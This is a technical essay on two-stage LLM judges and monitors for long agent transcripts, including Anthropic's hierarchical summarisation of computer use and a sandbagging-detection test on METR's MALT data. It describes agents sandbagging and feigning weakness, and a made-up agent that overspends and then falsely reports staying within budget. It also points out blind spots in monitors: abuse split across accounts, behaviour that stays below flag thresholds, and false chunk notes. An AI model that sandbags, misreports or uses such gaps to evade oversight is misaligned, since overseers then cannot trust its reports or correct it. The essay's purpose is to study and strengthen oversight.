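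Newer models' scores fall by very different amounts as texts get longer. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 of these models on texts from 8,000 to a million tokens. On average, a model's overall score was 24.3% lower when the range extended to a million tokens than when it stopped at 128,000. The drop was 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 60.5% for GLM-4.7 without reasoning. Some of the larger drops may come from missing text, since the test cuts out the middle of any text that exceeds a model's context window.

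The type of task matters as much as the model. GPT-5.2's retrieval score fell from 88 to 47 with the longer range, but it still scored 98 on learning from examples in the prompt. In *LEAPS* (2026), recall held fairly steady from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, while performance on state tracking (following how things change through a text) declined smoothly. A judge of agent runs does a lot of state tracking. So $T_0$ depends on both the task and the model. For a model like Opus 4.6 on an easy question, it may lie beyond the context window, where a single pass isn't possible.

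The second assumption is harder to defend for a system with only two stages. We can reasonably assume that a chunk judge does no worse on its 50,000 tokens when the rest of the transcript is longer, but the final judge has more notes to read. If the notes take up 1% of the transcript's length, the final judge is a single reader of a text that grows in proportion to $T$. By the first assumption, its loss should then also grow faster than $T$, so splitting would delay the collapse a long way but not prevent it.

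Xu and colleagues get around this by assuming that the loss from combining the notes grows no faster than the text, or that several layers of calls do the combining. But each extra layer can lose more information, as LLM×MapReduce's collapse step can. The task loss may also grow faster than the text, because any two chunks might hold the two halves of a violation, and the number of pairs rises from 66 with 12 chunks to 33,670 with 260.

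### A test on agent transcripts

The six tasks are very different from judging an agent. A small experiment with MALT, a dataset of agent transcripts from the evaluation organisation METR, comes closer. It covered 553 transcripts of up to 150,000 tokens each. The agent behaved normally in 293 of them and sandbagged (deliberately did worse than it could) in the rest.

GPT-4.1 mini scored each transcript for sandbagging from 0 to 100, once in a single pass and once in chunks of 20 messages. In the chunked version, a program took the highest chunk score as the result, with no final judge. A score of about 50 separated guilty from innocent transcripts in both versions.

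The chunk judges caught many transcripts that the single pass had missed:

| What the agent did | Share of single-pass misses that the chunk judges caught |
|---|---|
| Solved only part of the problem | about 93% |
| Pretended to be a weaker model | about 86% |
| Refused | about 45% |

The chunk judges did little better than the single pass on outright sabotage. Neither method caught any of the 53 transcripts in which the agent reasoned about aspects of the task it didn't need to consider, or any of the 17 in which it gave up with resources left. Both gave these transcripts scores near zero. Over the whole dataset, the single pass caught only one transcript that the chunk judges missed.

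The longest of these transcripts filled less than a sixth of GPT-4.1 mini's million-token window, and in OpenAI's tests the model always found a fact planted in a long text. Finding a sentence that answers a question seems to be easier than noticing that a stretch of behaviour is suspicious. Chunking may have helped in some categories because the signs of sandbagging there are close together. A refusal, for instance, may take up a single message, but nobody measured how close together the signs were. The 70 missed cases aren't evidence against splitting in particular, because the single pass missed them too.

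The chunked version raised no false alarms, even though its result was the highest score from any chunk. That is encouraging for the chunk judges, but it doesn't show how a final judge would have performed. A final judge might have rejected some correct flags or combined several weak hints into a new flag.

The result needs a larger test before anyone relies on it. The project took about 30 hours and used one small model, one chunk size and one threshold, so a stronger single-pass judge might close much of the gap. Except when they gave up, the agents behaved as they did because a prompt told them to. In the category with the largest gain, the prompt told the agent to leave part of the problem unsolved so that the user could learn, which is not a typical case of deception.

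### Whole transcripts against pieces in 2026

More recent comparisons on agent runs give splitting less support. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared six judging methods on 931 runs of agents operating Android phones. One method breaks the task into sub-goals and checks each in a sliding window of screenshots. The simplest method makes one call with 48 screenshots drawn evenly from the run. The simplest method was more accurate with all five models tested, by 3 to 13 percentage points. With GPT-5-mini, it used 3,500 tokens per run, against 18,800 for the sub-goal method. At 3,500 tokens, length causes hardly any confusion that splitting could reduce, so the result fits the three-loss account well enough.

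Runs in *OSWorld-Pro*, a benchmark for agents that operate desktop computers, are much longer, at about 145,000 tokens on average. The judge has to decide which sub-goals each step advances or completes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried three designs in turn. The first asked about every step and every sub-goal separately, which for an average run of 55 steps and 9 sub-goals means about 500 calls before any follow-up questions. The second made one call per step and listed the sub-goals that earlier steps had targeted. This needed fewer calls, but they had to run in sequence. Because the judge was reusing so much information from earlier calls, the third put the entire run into one request.

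That request can contain hundreds of screenshots and 500 megabytes of data, and only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models accepted it. The best of them matched 94.1% of the human labels for whether a sub-goal was complete, close to the 95.6% for human reviewers. It was much worse than the reviewers at recognising impossible sub-goals. The paper gives no accuracy figures for the two piecewise designs, so it shows that a single request can work well on long runs, but not that it works better than those designs.

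*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) directly compares reading a whole log with splitting it, on the harder task of finding the step where a failed run first went decisively wrong. The benchmark has 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps. DeepSeek-V4-Flash named the exact step in 7.6% of runs when it read the whole log at once, 5.3% when it went through the log step by step, and 3.4% when it repeatedly halved the log. On a sample of 200 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol also did best with the whole log, at 17.0%, compared with 13.0% going step by step and 15.5% halving.

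The paper's own method, which does split the log, reached 24.1% with DeepSeek and 30.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol. A model summarises each segment and proposes suspicious steps, and the final call reads the summaries alongside the original text of those steps. So the best result came from a split design whose final judge could see part of the source. The comparison doesn't control for the number of tokens, and the scores have a low ceiling because pairs of human annotators agreed on the exact step only 40.3% of the time.

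One advantage of splitting over letting a judge choose what to read is that some model reads every part of the transcript. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that judges with tools tend to settle early on a plausible diagnosis. On one benchmark, where the median log has 100,000 tokens, Claude Opus 4.8 had read about 20,000 tokens before giving its first answer. Prompting it to look for evidence it hadn't yet examined improved its diagnoses on long logs. On short logs, where it had already read most of the evidence, further prompting often made it change a right answer to a wrong one.

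As models improve, cost may become a better reason for splitting than accuracy. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models lose little or no accuracy when they work through long tasks in short contexts, using tools to read what they need. For three open-weight models, each generated token cost 3.6 to 7 times as much with a context window of 256,000 tokens as with one of 16,000. A judge would save less because it reads far more than it writes.

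## Anthropic's review of computer use through summaries of summaries

In the tests on agent transcripts, the judges looked for a fault in a single run. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, applies the two-stage design to everything one user does with Claude over many interactions. Some of the abuse it looks for doesn't show in any single interaction.

Anthropic launched computer use, a feature that lets Claude operate a computer by reading the screen, clicking and typing, in October 2024. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (February 2025), Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues explain why the usual safeguard, a classifier model that scores each interaction for harm, was not enough. The scores can't show harm that builds up over many interactions, and classifiers trained on known harms are poor at finding new ones. People could look for new harms in unflagged traffic,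 but there is far too much of it to read, and reading it raises privacy concerns. Anthropic therefore kept its classifiers and added a system that summarises interactions, then summarises the summaries.

### From single interactions to a report on one user

Each chunk here is one interaction, made up of a prompt and Claude's reply. It can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens with screenshots included. The first-stage model reduces it to a structured summary of a few hundred tokens, covering what the user wanted, any real-world outcomes, and metadata such as the languages used. Anthropic keeps the exact summarisation prompt secret to make attacks on the summariser harder.

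A second call reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from the same user. It writes a report that breaks the user's activity down by type, analyses possible harms and cites representative interactions. The instructions define several harm tiers, with examples of behaviour for each, and the model assigns one. Anthropic uses the tiers to decide which reports people should review. The model can also assign a tier to a single interaction, much as a classifier would.

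The compression is heavier than in the earlier examples. If a user has 300 interactions of 100,000 tokens each, and each summary is 300 tokens, the final judge reads 90,000 tokens instead of 30 million, or 0.3% of the original.

### Why a click farm shows only in the pattern

A click farm makes money by generating fake clicks on advertisements. Sumers and colleagues use it as their main example because a single click reveals so little about the user's intent. A user who asks Claude to click a button on a website may be testing the site or defrauding an advertiser.

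Suppose two users have 200 interactions each. The first has Claude press buttons on a website that the user is building. The second has Claude open 200 unrelated websites and click an advertisement on each. A classifier might reasonably give all 400 interactions a harm score of 0.02. The mean and the maximum would then be the same for both users, as would the result of any other formula applied to the scores. Scout's default "or" would combine 200 answers of "no" into a single "no".

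Written summaries make it possible to tell the two users apart. A summary for one user might read "clicked Submit on the sign-up form of the user's test site", and a summary for the other might read "opened a recipe blog and clicked a banner for a loan company". Neither describes a fault. But a model that reads 200 summaries of the second kind can notice that the user always clicks the advertisement and never reads the recipes or takes out a loan, which no first-stage reader could have established from a single chunk.

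For this to work, the summaries have to record ordinary activity as well as suspected faults. A chunk judge told to report only abuse would have nothing to write about any of the 200 clicks. If notes with "NO INFORMATION" were then dropped, as in LLM×MapReduce, the final judge would receive an empty prompt. Anthropic's format avoids this because every interaction has an intent and most have an outcome, whether or not anything is wrong.

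The intent field can mislead, though, because the first-stage model has to infer the user's purpose from one interaction. For a single click, the innocent guess is usually right, and "The user is testing a web page" is a sensible summary whether the user is a tester or a click farm. But two hundred such summaries would make the click farm look like a tester. It would be safer to record what Claude clicked and on which site, alongside the guessed purpose. Since the prompt is secret, outsiders can't tell how literally Anthropic's summaries describe actions.

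A list of known harms helps the summariser select what to record. If the list includes click farms, for example, the summariser is more likely to record which advertisement Claude clicked. It records the details of an unlisted pattern only if they would fit in a general description anyway.

Anthropic also instructs the system to flag clearly harmful use that isn't on its list. Sumers and colleagues report that the system flagged attempts to buy explosive precursors and components, which the list did not cover. These catches are useful, but an attempt to buy explosive precursors is alarming by itself, so the example doesn't show that the second stage can detect a new kind of harm made up of actions that each look ordinary.

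Sumers and colleagues also don't report catching a click farm. Apart from known red-teamers probing the system on purpose, the most harmful behaviour they had seen was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. The click farm is a good argument for the second stage, but the published evidence doesn't include a case of this kind.

Reviewing each user separately limits what the final judge can find. If an operator spreads the 200 clicks over 50 accounts, each user's report contains only four. Clio, another Anthropic system, might detect such a pattern because it clusters interactions from many users, but it gives a broad view of usage and does not examine individual users in depth.

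### How people check the reports

People check the final judge's conclusions. A reviewer first reads the report on the user. If the reviewer agrees that it points to a possible violation, they read the interactions the report cites and a random sample of the user's other prompts. If the violation is real, Anthropic can then warn or ban the user.

The citations save a lot of reading, but the model that made the accusation also chose them. The random sample is a check on that choice. For example, if the report describes most of a user's activity as advertising fraud, but a random sample of 20 prompts contains only one or two clicks on advertisements, the report is probably exaggerated.

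Random samples are much less useful when abuse is rare. If 10% of a user's interactions are abusive, a sample of 20 has about an 88% chance of including at least one abusive interaction (1 − 0.9²⁰). If 1% are abusive, the chance is about 18%, and the reviewer has to rely on the citations. To recognize a click farm, the reviewer has to compare several interactions, because a single click looks harmless.

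This procedure can correct false alarms, but it does little about misses, because a reviewer has no reason to open the interactions behind a report that leaves out the abuse.

### What Anthropic measured

Members of Anthropic's Safeguards team compared first-stage summaries with the original interactions, using material from both internal red-teaming and real use. They rated each summary for accuracy, meaning that it contained nothing invented, and for completeness, meaning that it captured everything important. The scale had four points:

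- "Yes": fully accurate, or containing all the relevant information.
- "Mostly": minor deficiencies.
- "Partially": major deficiencies.
- "No": misleading, or missing critical information.

The raters scored 96% of the summaries "Mostly" or better for accuracy, which Anthropic treats as accurate enough to judge harm, and found 98% sufficiently complete. The summariser was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so newer models may well do better. Sumers and colleagues don't give the number of summaries or separate results for red-teaming and real use.

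These are good results for summaries of single interactions, but weaker evidence that the summaries contain what the second stage needs. A rater who compares one click with its summary sees only what the first-stage model saw, and can't know that the advertiser's name will matter once 199 similar clicks turn up. The rater could fairly mark "the user is testing a web page" as complete. The same difficulty arises in the three-loss account when defining an ideal note. A better test would have people read a user's whole history before deciding which details each summary should have kept.

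Even if the 98% is taken at face value, small omissions add up. If a pattern depends on ten particular summaries, and each is complete with an independent probability of 0.98, the chance that all ten are complete is

$$0.98^{10} \approx 0.82.$$

So the final judge would lack part of the evidence in about 18% of such cases. If each summary also has an independent 0.96 probability of being accurate, the chance that all ten are accurate and complete falls to about 54%.

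Omissions matter less for a click farm, because detecting it doesn't depend on any particular ten clicks. If there are 12 clicks and any ten complete summaries will do, the chance of having enough rises from 82% to 99.8%. With 200 clicks, independent omissions hardly matter. Omissions are most likely to hide cases in which every piece is needed, such as the protected folder that an agent empties seven chunks after the user's instruction.

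However, omissions are unlikely to be independent. A summariser that omits an advertiser's name as a trivial detail will probably do so every time. The calculation is therefore too pessimistic for a chain of ten essential summaries, which has a 98% chance of success if the ten are always complete or incomplete together. It is far too optimistic for the click farm, because the same omission can remove all 200 pieces of evidence at once.

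Anthropic has published much less about the second stage. Sumers and colleagues explain that the quality of user-level reports is harder to measure because the reports contain more abstract inferences. They found them "highly reliable indicators of usage patterns" in practice, but give no ratings of completeness. They also measured the precision and recall of the harm tiers against the reviewers' judgments and used the results to improve the prompt, but did not publish the figures.

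Even a published recall figure would be hard to interpret, because the reviewers' judgments start from the reports. Suppose 20 users are abusing the system, the reports reveal the abuse of 15, and the harm tiers flag 14 of those. Recall is 93% if measured against the 15 cases that reviewers could recognise from the reports, but 70% if measured against all 20. Finding the other five would mean reading the original interactions of users whose reports looked innocent, which is the kind of reading Anthropic wanted to avoid. It would be less work to plant a known number of simulated abusers in the traffic and count how many the system flags.

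### An outside test on single runs

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, tried Anthropic's method on a smaller scale, applying it to individual runs. They gave agents 52 harmful computer tasks, such as disabling a firewall or installing a backdoor, with a limit of 15 steps per run. Their ordinary monitor judged each run as it progressed and labelled it malicious if it raised a flag at any step. The alternative summarised the individual interactions and then combined the summaries into a report.

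With Claude 4 Sonnet as both agent and monitor, the ordinary monitor detected 40 of the 52 malicious tasks (76.9%) when it could also read the instruction and the agent's reasoning. Tian and colleagues report that summarising improved detection by up to 13%. They don't specify whether this is a relative increase, which would be about five more tasks, or percentage points, which would be about seven. The improvement was smaller when the monitor was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model.

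The result is encouraging, but every task in the comparison was malicious. A monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100%, so some of the gain could come from flagging more readily. The agent also refused 23 of the 52 tasks, so in many runs the monitor only had to recognise a harmful request. The runs had at most 15 steps, too few to show how well the method works with hundreds of summaries.

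One of the ordinary monitor's mistakes should concern anyone who designs a second stage, because it shows that wider context can make an agent's actions look innocent as well as harmful. An agent was told to overheat a computer's processor until the machine shut down. The monitor recognised this as harmful when it saw only the commands, but when it could also read the agent's reasoning, it decided that the overall sequence looked like a legitimate stress test.

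The agents in this test also send their full history again at every step. If Anthropic's computer-use traffic works the same way, neighbouring summaries overlap, and an early action may appear in dozens of them. This would give the first stage several chances to record the action. It could also make a single click on an advertisement look like repeated clicks, unless the summaries separate new actions from old ones.

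### Later uses at Anthropic

When Sumers and colleagues published the method, they were extending it to advanced cyber risks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (August 2025) mentions applying it to computer use and potentially harmful cyber activity. It describes the same design and gives a new example, an automated influence operation. Hundreds of political posts in different voices from one account may be unusual even if each post is ordinary on its own.

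In its *Risk Report* of February 2026, Anthropic describes a related tool for monitoring its employees' use of Claude Code, this time to catch misbehaviour by the model. A supervisor model, Claude Opus 4.5, checks a sample of the agent's code edits and commands, along with the earlier actions in the same run, and raises about 10,000 flags a week. Claude Sonnet 4.5 filters out common kinds of false alarm, and a "recursive summarization tool" running on the same model analyses the remaining transcripts. A researcher then reads the summaries and about 20 of the transcripts each week. Anthropic doesn't explain whether the summarization tool combines parts of one transcript, several transcripts, or both.

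In the computer-use system, the summaries include activity that looks harmless, so the final judge can find a pattern in it. In the Claude Code system, a transcript reaches the summariser only after the supervisor has flagged it. If an agent did something slightly odd in each of 200 runs, but no single run was odd enough to flag, none of them would reach the summariser.

Anthropic reports that the supervisor's recall was 91% on 187 synthetic runs with subtle attacks, and 98% to 100% on two smaller sets of simpler or outside examples. It left the false-alarm filter out of these tests and gives no figures for the summarisation tool. The recall of the whole chain, from a harmful action to a summary that makes the researcher look closer, is therefore unknown.

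## Behavior Judge: choosing among agent runs from written step descriptions

Behavior Judge, a system from Simular Research, reads written descriptions of several runs at the same computer task and picks one run. Its choices are easier to check than Anthropic's reports on users because a benchmark's scripts test whether the chosen run completed the task. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues first described the system in October 2025 in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, which they revised in February 2026.

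Behavior Judge is based on the observation that an agent that fails a task once often succeeds on another attempt. Running the agent ten times is therefore useful, as long as there is a way to recognise a good run.

### Describing the steps

The agent works on a desktop by clicking and typing, and it can also call a coding agent that runs Python or Bash. In Behavior Judge, a chunk is a single step, consisting of the screen before the action, the action, and the screen afterwards. A model reads all three and writes a short note on what changed.

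An agent may believe that it clicked Save when it missed the button. To help catch such errors, the program marks where the pointer will act on the first screenshot and adds an enlarged crop of the same area from the second. It waits three seconds before taking the second screenshot so that a slow page has time to load.

For a run of $T$ steps, the final judge receives

$$(s_0, \phi_0, \phi_1, \ldots, \phi_{T-1}, s_T),$$

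where each $\phi$ is a step description, and $s_0$ and $s_T$ are the first and last screenshots. So it doesn't decide from notes alone. The last screenshot is valuable evidence on OSWorld, the main benchmark, because many of its tasks depend on the state in which the agent leaves the computer. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues didn't test the judge without the two screenshots, so nobody knows how much of its accuracy comes from them.

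The judge gets all the runs in one multiple-choice question and has to cite the descriptions in its reasoning. On 361 OSWorld tasks, GPT-5 runs succeeded 62.6% of the time on average, and the run the judge chose from ten succeeded 69.9% of the time. For GPT-5 Mini, the rate rose from 49.8% to 60.2%.

Scoring the runs separately worked much less well. An adapted version of WebJudge, a judge for web agents, scored each of ten GPT-5 Mini runs from 1 to 5, and the program chose the run with the highest score. This reached 50.4%, barely better than picking at random. A five-point scale leaves many ties, which the program broke at random, whereas a comparison forces the judge to look for a difference. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues don't specify whether WebJudge read the same step descriptions, so a difference in input may explain some of the gap.

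### Why changes are better than screens

The same ten GPT-5 Mini runs served for a comparison of what the final judge reads:

| Input to the final judge | Success rate | Gain over the average run |
|---|---|---|
| Step descriptions | 60.2% | 10.4 points |
| Captions of single screens | 56.8% | 7.0 points |
| Screenshots | 56.0% | 6.2 points |
| Summary of the run in 3–6 sentences | 55.0% | 5.2 points |

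When each caption describes a single screen, every change is a cross-chunk fact. If a click on Save fails, the captions before and after it might both read "a spreadsheet with a Save dialog". To detect the failure, the final judge has to compare the two captions and rely on the captioner to have mentioned any difference. A model given both screens and the click can write "the agent clicked beside the Save button and the dialog stayed open".

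Comparing two screens may not account for all of the step descriptions' 3.4-point lead over captions. The descriptions' writer also saw the action and, for clicks, the enlarged crop, while the captioner saw one screenshot at a time. Nobody tested descriptions of changes without the crop.

The screenshot result is weak evidence of how well a judge could do with the full visual record. Context limits restricted the judge to 50 screenshots in total, or five per run with ten runs, so the screenshots could easily miss a decisive click.

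The 3.4 points amount to about 12 of the 361 tasks, and the paper gives no error range. In another test, the success rate was 68.0% when the judge chose from four runs and 66.9% when it chose from five, so differences of about a point, including the gain from having the judge cite the descriptions, probably mean little.

A further experiment varied the models that wrote and read the notes. The runs came from Qwen3-VL-30B, a small open-weight model, and succeeded 33.3% of the time on average:

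| | Qwen3 as final judge | GPT-5 as final judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 writes the notes | 40.9% | 49.4% |
| GPT-5 writes the notes | 44.7% | 51.5% |

A stronger final judge added 7 to 9 points, and a stronger note writer added 2 to 4. A designer who can use only one strong model should apparently make it the final judge, which also costs less to run than the note writer. But the final judge also saw the first and last screenshots, and the stronger model may have gained by reading those better. The note writer could matter more in a system where the final judge has only notes.

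### Costs and current scores

With GPT-5, one run cost $0.72 on average, the descriptions cost $0.11, and judging among ten runs cost $0.03. The $0.11 is probably for describing one run, given the number of screenshots involved. If so, a task with ten runs costs $7.20 + $1.10 + $0.03 = $8.33. Descriptions and judging make up less than a seventh of that, and the rest goes to running the agent ten times to gain 7.3 points.

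Simular reached its best score, 72.6%, in December 2025, according to *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* (Cross, 2026). It used five runs from GPT-5 and five from Claude Opus 4.5, and narrowly passed the human score of 72.36%. Newer models now do better in one attempt. In August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% without selection among several runs, and the top agent at 90.2%.

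Selection among runs could improve results more on OSWorld 2.0, the harder successor to OSWorld. Steel.dev lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% with partial credit and 41.7% when only fully completed tasks count. Anthropic changed some of the tasks and the grading for that run. Sai, a newer agent from Simular, scores 73.0% with partial credit and 28.25% without.

### How often the judge chose well

On 159 of the 361 tasks, some of the ten GPT-5 runs succeeded and others failed, so the choice of run affected the result. Behavior Judge chose a successful run, as scored by the benchmark's scripts, on 78.4% of these tasks.

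A random choice of run would have succeeded on about 62% of the mixed tasks, compared with 78% for Behavior Judge. The overall rate of 69.9% is about 252 tasks. About 125 of these come from the 159 mixed tasks, so all ten runs must have succeeded on the other 127 or so. The average run succeeded on 226 tasks, which leaves about 98 of the mixed ones. A perfect judge would have brought the overall score to about 79%, so Behavior Judge achieved a little over two fifths of the possible gain over a random choice.

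Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues then inspected the 35 choices that the scripts had marked wrong. They counted 23 of them as correct, because a script may check for only one solution when several are valid. This raised the judge's accuracy to 92.8%.

Faulty scripts are a known problem. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Qian, 2026) audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. The share is far higher among Simular's 35 cases, but a judge had already disagreed with the script in all of them, so they should contain more script errors than an ordinary sample.

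The inspection could only raise the score, though. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues don't report checking the roughly 124 choices that the scripts had accepted, and some of those may have been wrong. There is also no comparable random baseline for the 92.8%, because a person might also have accepted many of the runs that the scripts rejected and the judge did not choose.

Choosing gets harder when the runs come from a wider mix of models. With one run each from GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, at least one run succeeded on 80.5% of tasks, but the judge's choice succeeded on only 68.4%. With four Opus runs, those figures were 74.5% and 69.9%. The judge's choices were slightly worse with the wider mix partly because it contained more failed runs that the judge had to reject.

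### False descriptions

Eight of the 12 remaining mistakes came from false descriptions. In one task, the user wanted more vibrant colours in a photo. The agent set the vibrancy to −17.0, which makes the colours duller, but the note writer missed the minus sign and recorded a change to 17.0.

A judge that has only the notes cannot catch this mistake. "The agent changed vibrancy to 17.0" is clear and specific, and describes exactly what a successful run would do. The notes on the other steps don't contradict it. The last screenshot can reveal the mistake, but only if the number is still on the screen or the duller colours are obvious. Asking the judge to cite its evidence doesn't help, because it can cite the false note.

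Such errors become more likely as the judge chooses among more runs. If each failed run has a 3% chance of a false note that hides its failure, the chance that at least one of six failed runs has such a note is 1 − 0.97⁶, or about 17%. The judge may still prefer a run that succeeded, but the notes no longer give it a reason to.

### Longer descriptions

In the other four cases, the judge preferred a failed run with many described steps to a successful one that had done most of the work in code. In one of these cases, the task was to hide the spreadsheet rows that contained "N/A". In the successful run, the coding agent hid them, and the main agent checked the result and stopped. In the failed run, the main agent didn't recognise that the coding agent had already done the work, and tried to do it again by hand.

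Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues attribute this to the richer descriptions. A run with 20 clicks produces 20 notes, many of which describe sensible progress, while a script that does everything at once produces one. If the judge treats more described activity as a sign of merit, it will favour the slower run, even when the extra activity only undid earlier work.

Four cases are too few to establish that length is the cause, and there are two other plausible explanations. The first is that the note on the successful step may have reported almost no visible change. The note writer compares screenshots, and an application that is already open may not show a change that a script has made to its file. The agent's instructions mention this problem and require it to close and reopen the application.

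The judge's instructions may also have contributed. The published prompt tells the judge to expect agents to use the software's built-in features and "not hacky methods", which could count against a script. But it also tells the judge to consider efficiency when two runs meet the guidelines equally well, which should favour the shorter run. The prompt refers to each run's full sequence of screenshots, so it may not be the exact version used with written descriptions.

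To separate these explanations, someone could take pairs of runs with known outcomes, add accurate but irrelevant steps to the notes on the failed run, and count how often the judge changes its choice. If length is the problem, organising the notes by requirement instead of by step would help, with one entry in every run for whether the N/A rows are hidden. If missing evidence is the problem, the note writer needs the script, its output and a comparison of the file before and after.

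A judge of a single long transcript could have the same weakness. If an agent retries a command 40 times, the notes on several chunks will describe its effort, while the one line that deletes a protected folder will take up only part of one note.

### Selecting coding runs from summaries

Kim, Yang and colleagues applied a similar method to coding agents in *Scaling Test-Time Compute for Agentic Coding* (April 2026). They ran each agent 16 times per task and had a model write a structured summary of each run's hypotheses, decisions, progress and failures. A judge then compared the summaries in pairs, with eight votes per pair, until one run remained.

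With Claude Sonnet 4.5, selection raised the success rate from 67.4% to 73.6% on SWE-bench Verified, and from 40.6% to 54.6% on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents. The judge also chose better from summaries than from full records of the runs, for both models and both benchmarks in the comparison. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the noise in full records, such as repeated terminal output and abandoned attempts.

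Short summaries did worst in Simular's test, but that is compatible with Kim and colleagues' result. A coding run is already text, so the summariser doesn't have to read small numbers off a screen, and the structured format probably keeps more information than three to six free-form sentences. Kim and colleagues also use a single call to read the entire run and write its summary, so facts spread across chunks are less of a problem. This requires runs short enough to fit in one call. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 41 steps on SWE-bench Verified.

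Kim and colleagues found pairwise comparison better than comparing all 16 runs at once, whereas Behavior Judge did at least as well comparing all the runs at once as comparing them in pairs. Simular tested Behavior Judge with only two to five runs, though, and a judge can presumably keep five accounts apart more easily than 16. The tournament also takes more calls, since reducing 16 runs to one requires 15 comparisons, or 120 calls with eight votes each.

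Kim and colleagues also use the summaries as advice for new runs. The judge selects four summaries, and the agent starts the task again with those four in its prompt. On 100 SWE-bench tasks, Sonnet's success rate rose from 69.9% to 78.1% with four selected summaries and to 75.1% with four random ones. With the summary of only one earlier run, it reached 70.9%.

This reuse can also spread mistakes. With Opus on the full benchmark, the number of tasks on which all 16 runs succeeded rose from 209 to 350 out of 500 in the second round, but the number on which every run failed also rose. When none of the four summarised runs had succeeded, the new runs succeeded only 0.1% of the time. Most of those tasks were probably hard, so this figure doesn't measure how often bad advice made an otherwise successful run fail.

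### Training on written accounts

Using a judge's account in training, unlike using it to select among runs, can change how the agent behaves afterwards. *What and When to Distill* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B, on household tasks in a text world (ALFWorld) and shopping tasks on a simulated website (WebShop).

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a run one reward for success or failure, so a decisive action and a pointless one get the same credit. Li and colleagues add a teacher, a recent copy of the agent that also reads some information about how the run went. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent gave to a piece of an action, and $q$ the probability that the teacher gives it with hindsight. The program weights the update for that piece by

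$$w = \operatorname{clip}\left((q/p)^{\operatorname{sgn}(A)},\; w_{\min},\; w_{\max}\right),$$

where $A$ is positive if the run did better than the other attempts at the task and negative if it did worse. If $p = 0.50$ and $q = 0.55$, the weight is 1.10 in a good run, so the agent learns more from that piece. In a bad run it is 0.91, so the penalty is smaller. The influence of these weights fades as training goes on.

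The hindsight can be the environment's raw response to each action, or a judge's short account of the whole run. The judge's prompt asks for a first sentence on whether the run succeeded, then what went right or wrong, then the most useful lesson. The ablation compared two judges:

| What the teacher reads | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher (ordinary reinforcement learning) | 75.3% | 64.1% |
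| Raw response to each action | 90.0% | 80.1% |
| Raw responses and a successful run | 90.4% | 81.3% |
| Account by Kimi-K2.6 | 86.7% | 78.1% |
| Account by Kimi-K2.6, which also saw a successful run | 89.4% | 81.8% |
| Account by Qwen2.5-7B | 76.4% | 69.2% |
| Account by Qwen2.5-7B, which also saw a successful run | 76.7% | 68.8% |

A good account was about as useful as the raw responses. A poor account added about one point on ALFWorld and five on WebShop. Li and colleagues suspect that Qwen's window of 32,000 tokens cut off parts of the long WebShop runs, while Kimi's window of 256,000 tokens could usually hold a whole run. Truncation can't be the main reason on ALFWorld, where the observations are short and the gap between the judges was still more than ten points. Kimi is also far more capable than the agent, so its accounts may have included knowledge of how to do the tasks as well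 as a description of the run.

The weighting limits the harm from a false account, because the reward still determines whether the update encourages or discourages an action. The protection is incomplete because the training objective also has a small term that pulls the agent's actions directly towards the teacher's.

In *SWE-Trail* (2026), a judge helps collect training data by comparing two continuations of a coding run from the same checkpoint. The program shuffles the labels so that the judge can't tell which continuation is which, and the judge must return a tie unless one has made demonstrably better progress. Behavior Judge can't return a tie, though a tie might have been the right answer when one run had many notes and the other had few.

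No published training run appears to use a full two-stage judge as its reward. The nearest case is the coding pipeline of Ye and colleagues, which used such a judge to select training examples. If a judge used as a reward gave longer notes higher scores, so that a run with 20 visible clicks outscored a run with one correct script, the agent would learn to click rather than write scripts.

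## Facts spread across chunks that never reach the final judge

Eight of Behavior Judge's mistakes started with a false description. A two-stage judge can also be wrong when every note is true, if the notes leave out part of a fact that is spread across several chunks.

### A purchase split over two chunks

In this invented run, a user asks an agent to buy six chairs for a meeting room and to spend no more than €500 without asking first. The agent buys them in two orders of €270 each, €540 in total. A program cuts the transcript into four chunks, and each chunk judge must decide whether the agent broke any of the user's instructions.

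| Chunk | What happens | The chunk judge's note |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user asks for the chairs and sets the limit. The agent compares shops. | The user asked for six chairs, with a limit of €500. The agent compared four shops and bought nothing. No violation. |
| 2 | The agent orders three chairs at €90 each. | The agent ordered three chairs, checked the delivery address and saved the receipt. No violation. |
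| 3 | The agent orders three more at the same price. | The agent ordered three chairs and arranged delivery for Thursday. No violation. |
| 4 | The agent writes to the user. | The agent reported that all six chairs are on the way and that it kept to the €500 limit. No violation. |

The final judge reads in note 1 that the limit was €500 and in note 4 that the agent reported staying within it. No note contradicts that report, so the final judge finds no violation.

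Each note is true and reasonable. Three office chairs for €270 is an ordinary purchase, and the judges of chunks 2 and 3 had no access to the limit. Adding the limit to their question wouldn't have been enough, because each order is well under €500. The judge of chunk 4 had the limit but not the receipts.

Note 4 at least attributes the claim to the agent. The chunk judge could easily have written a shorter note, "The agent kept to the €500 limit", which would have presented the claim as the judge's own finding.

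### Kinds of fact at risk

Small changes to the chair run give seven kinds of fact that chunk judges are likely to leave out:

- A rule set early and broken late, as in the example of the protected folder. A long run may open with dozens of instructions, and the judge of chunk 1 may not have room for them all.
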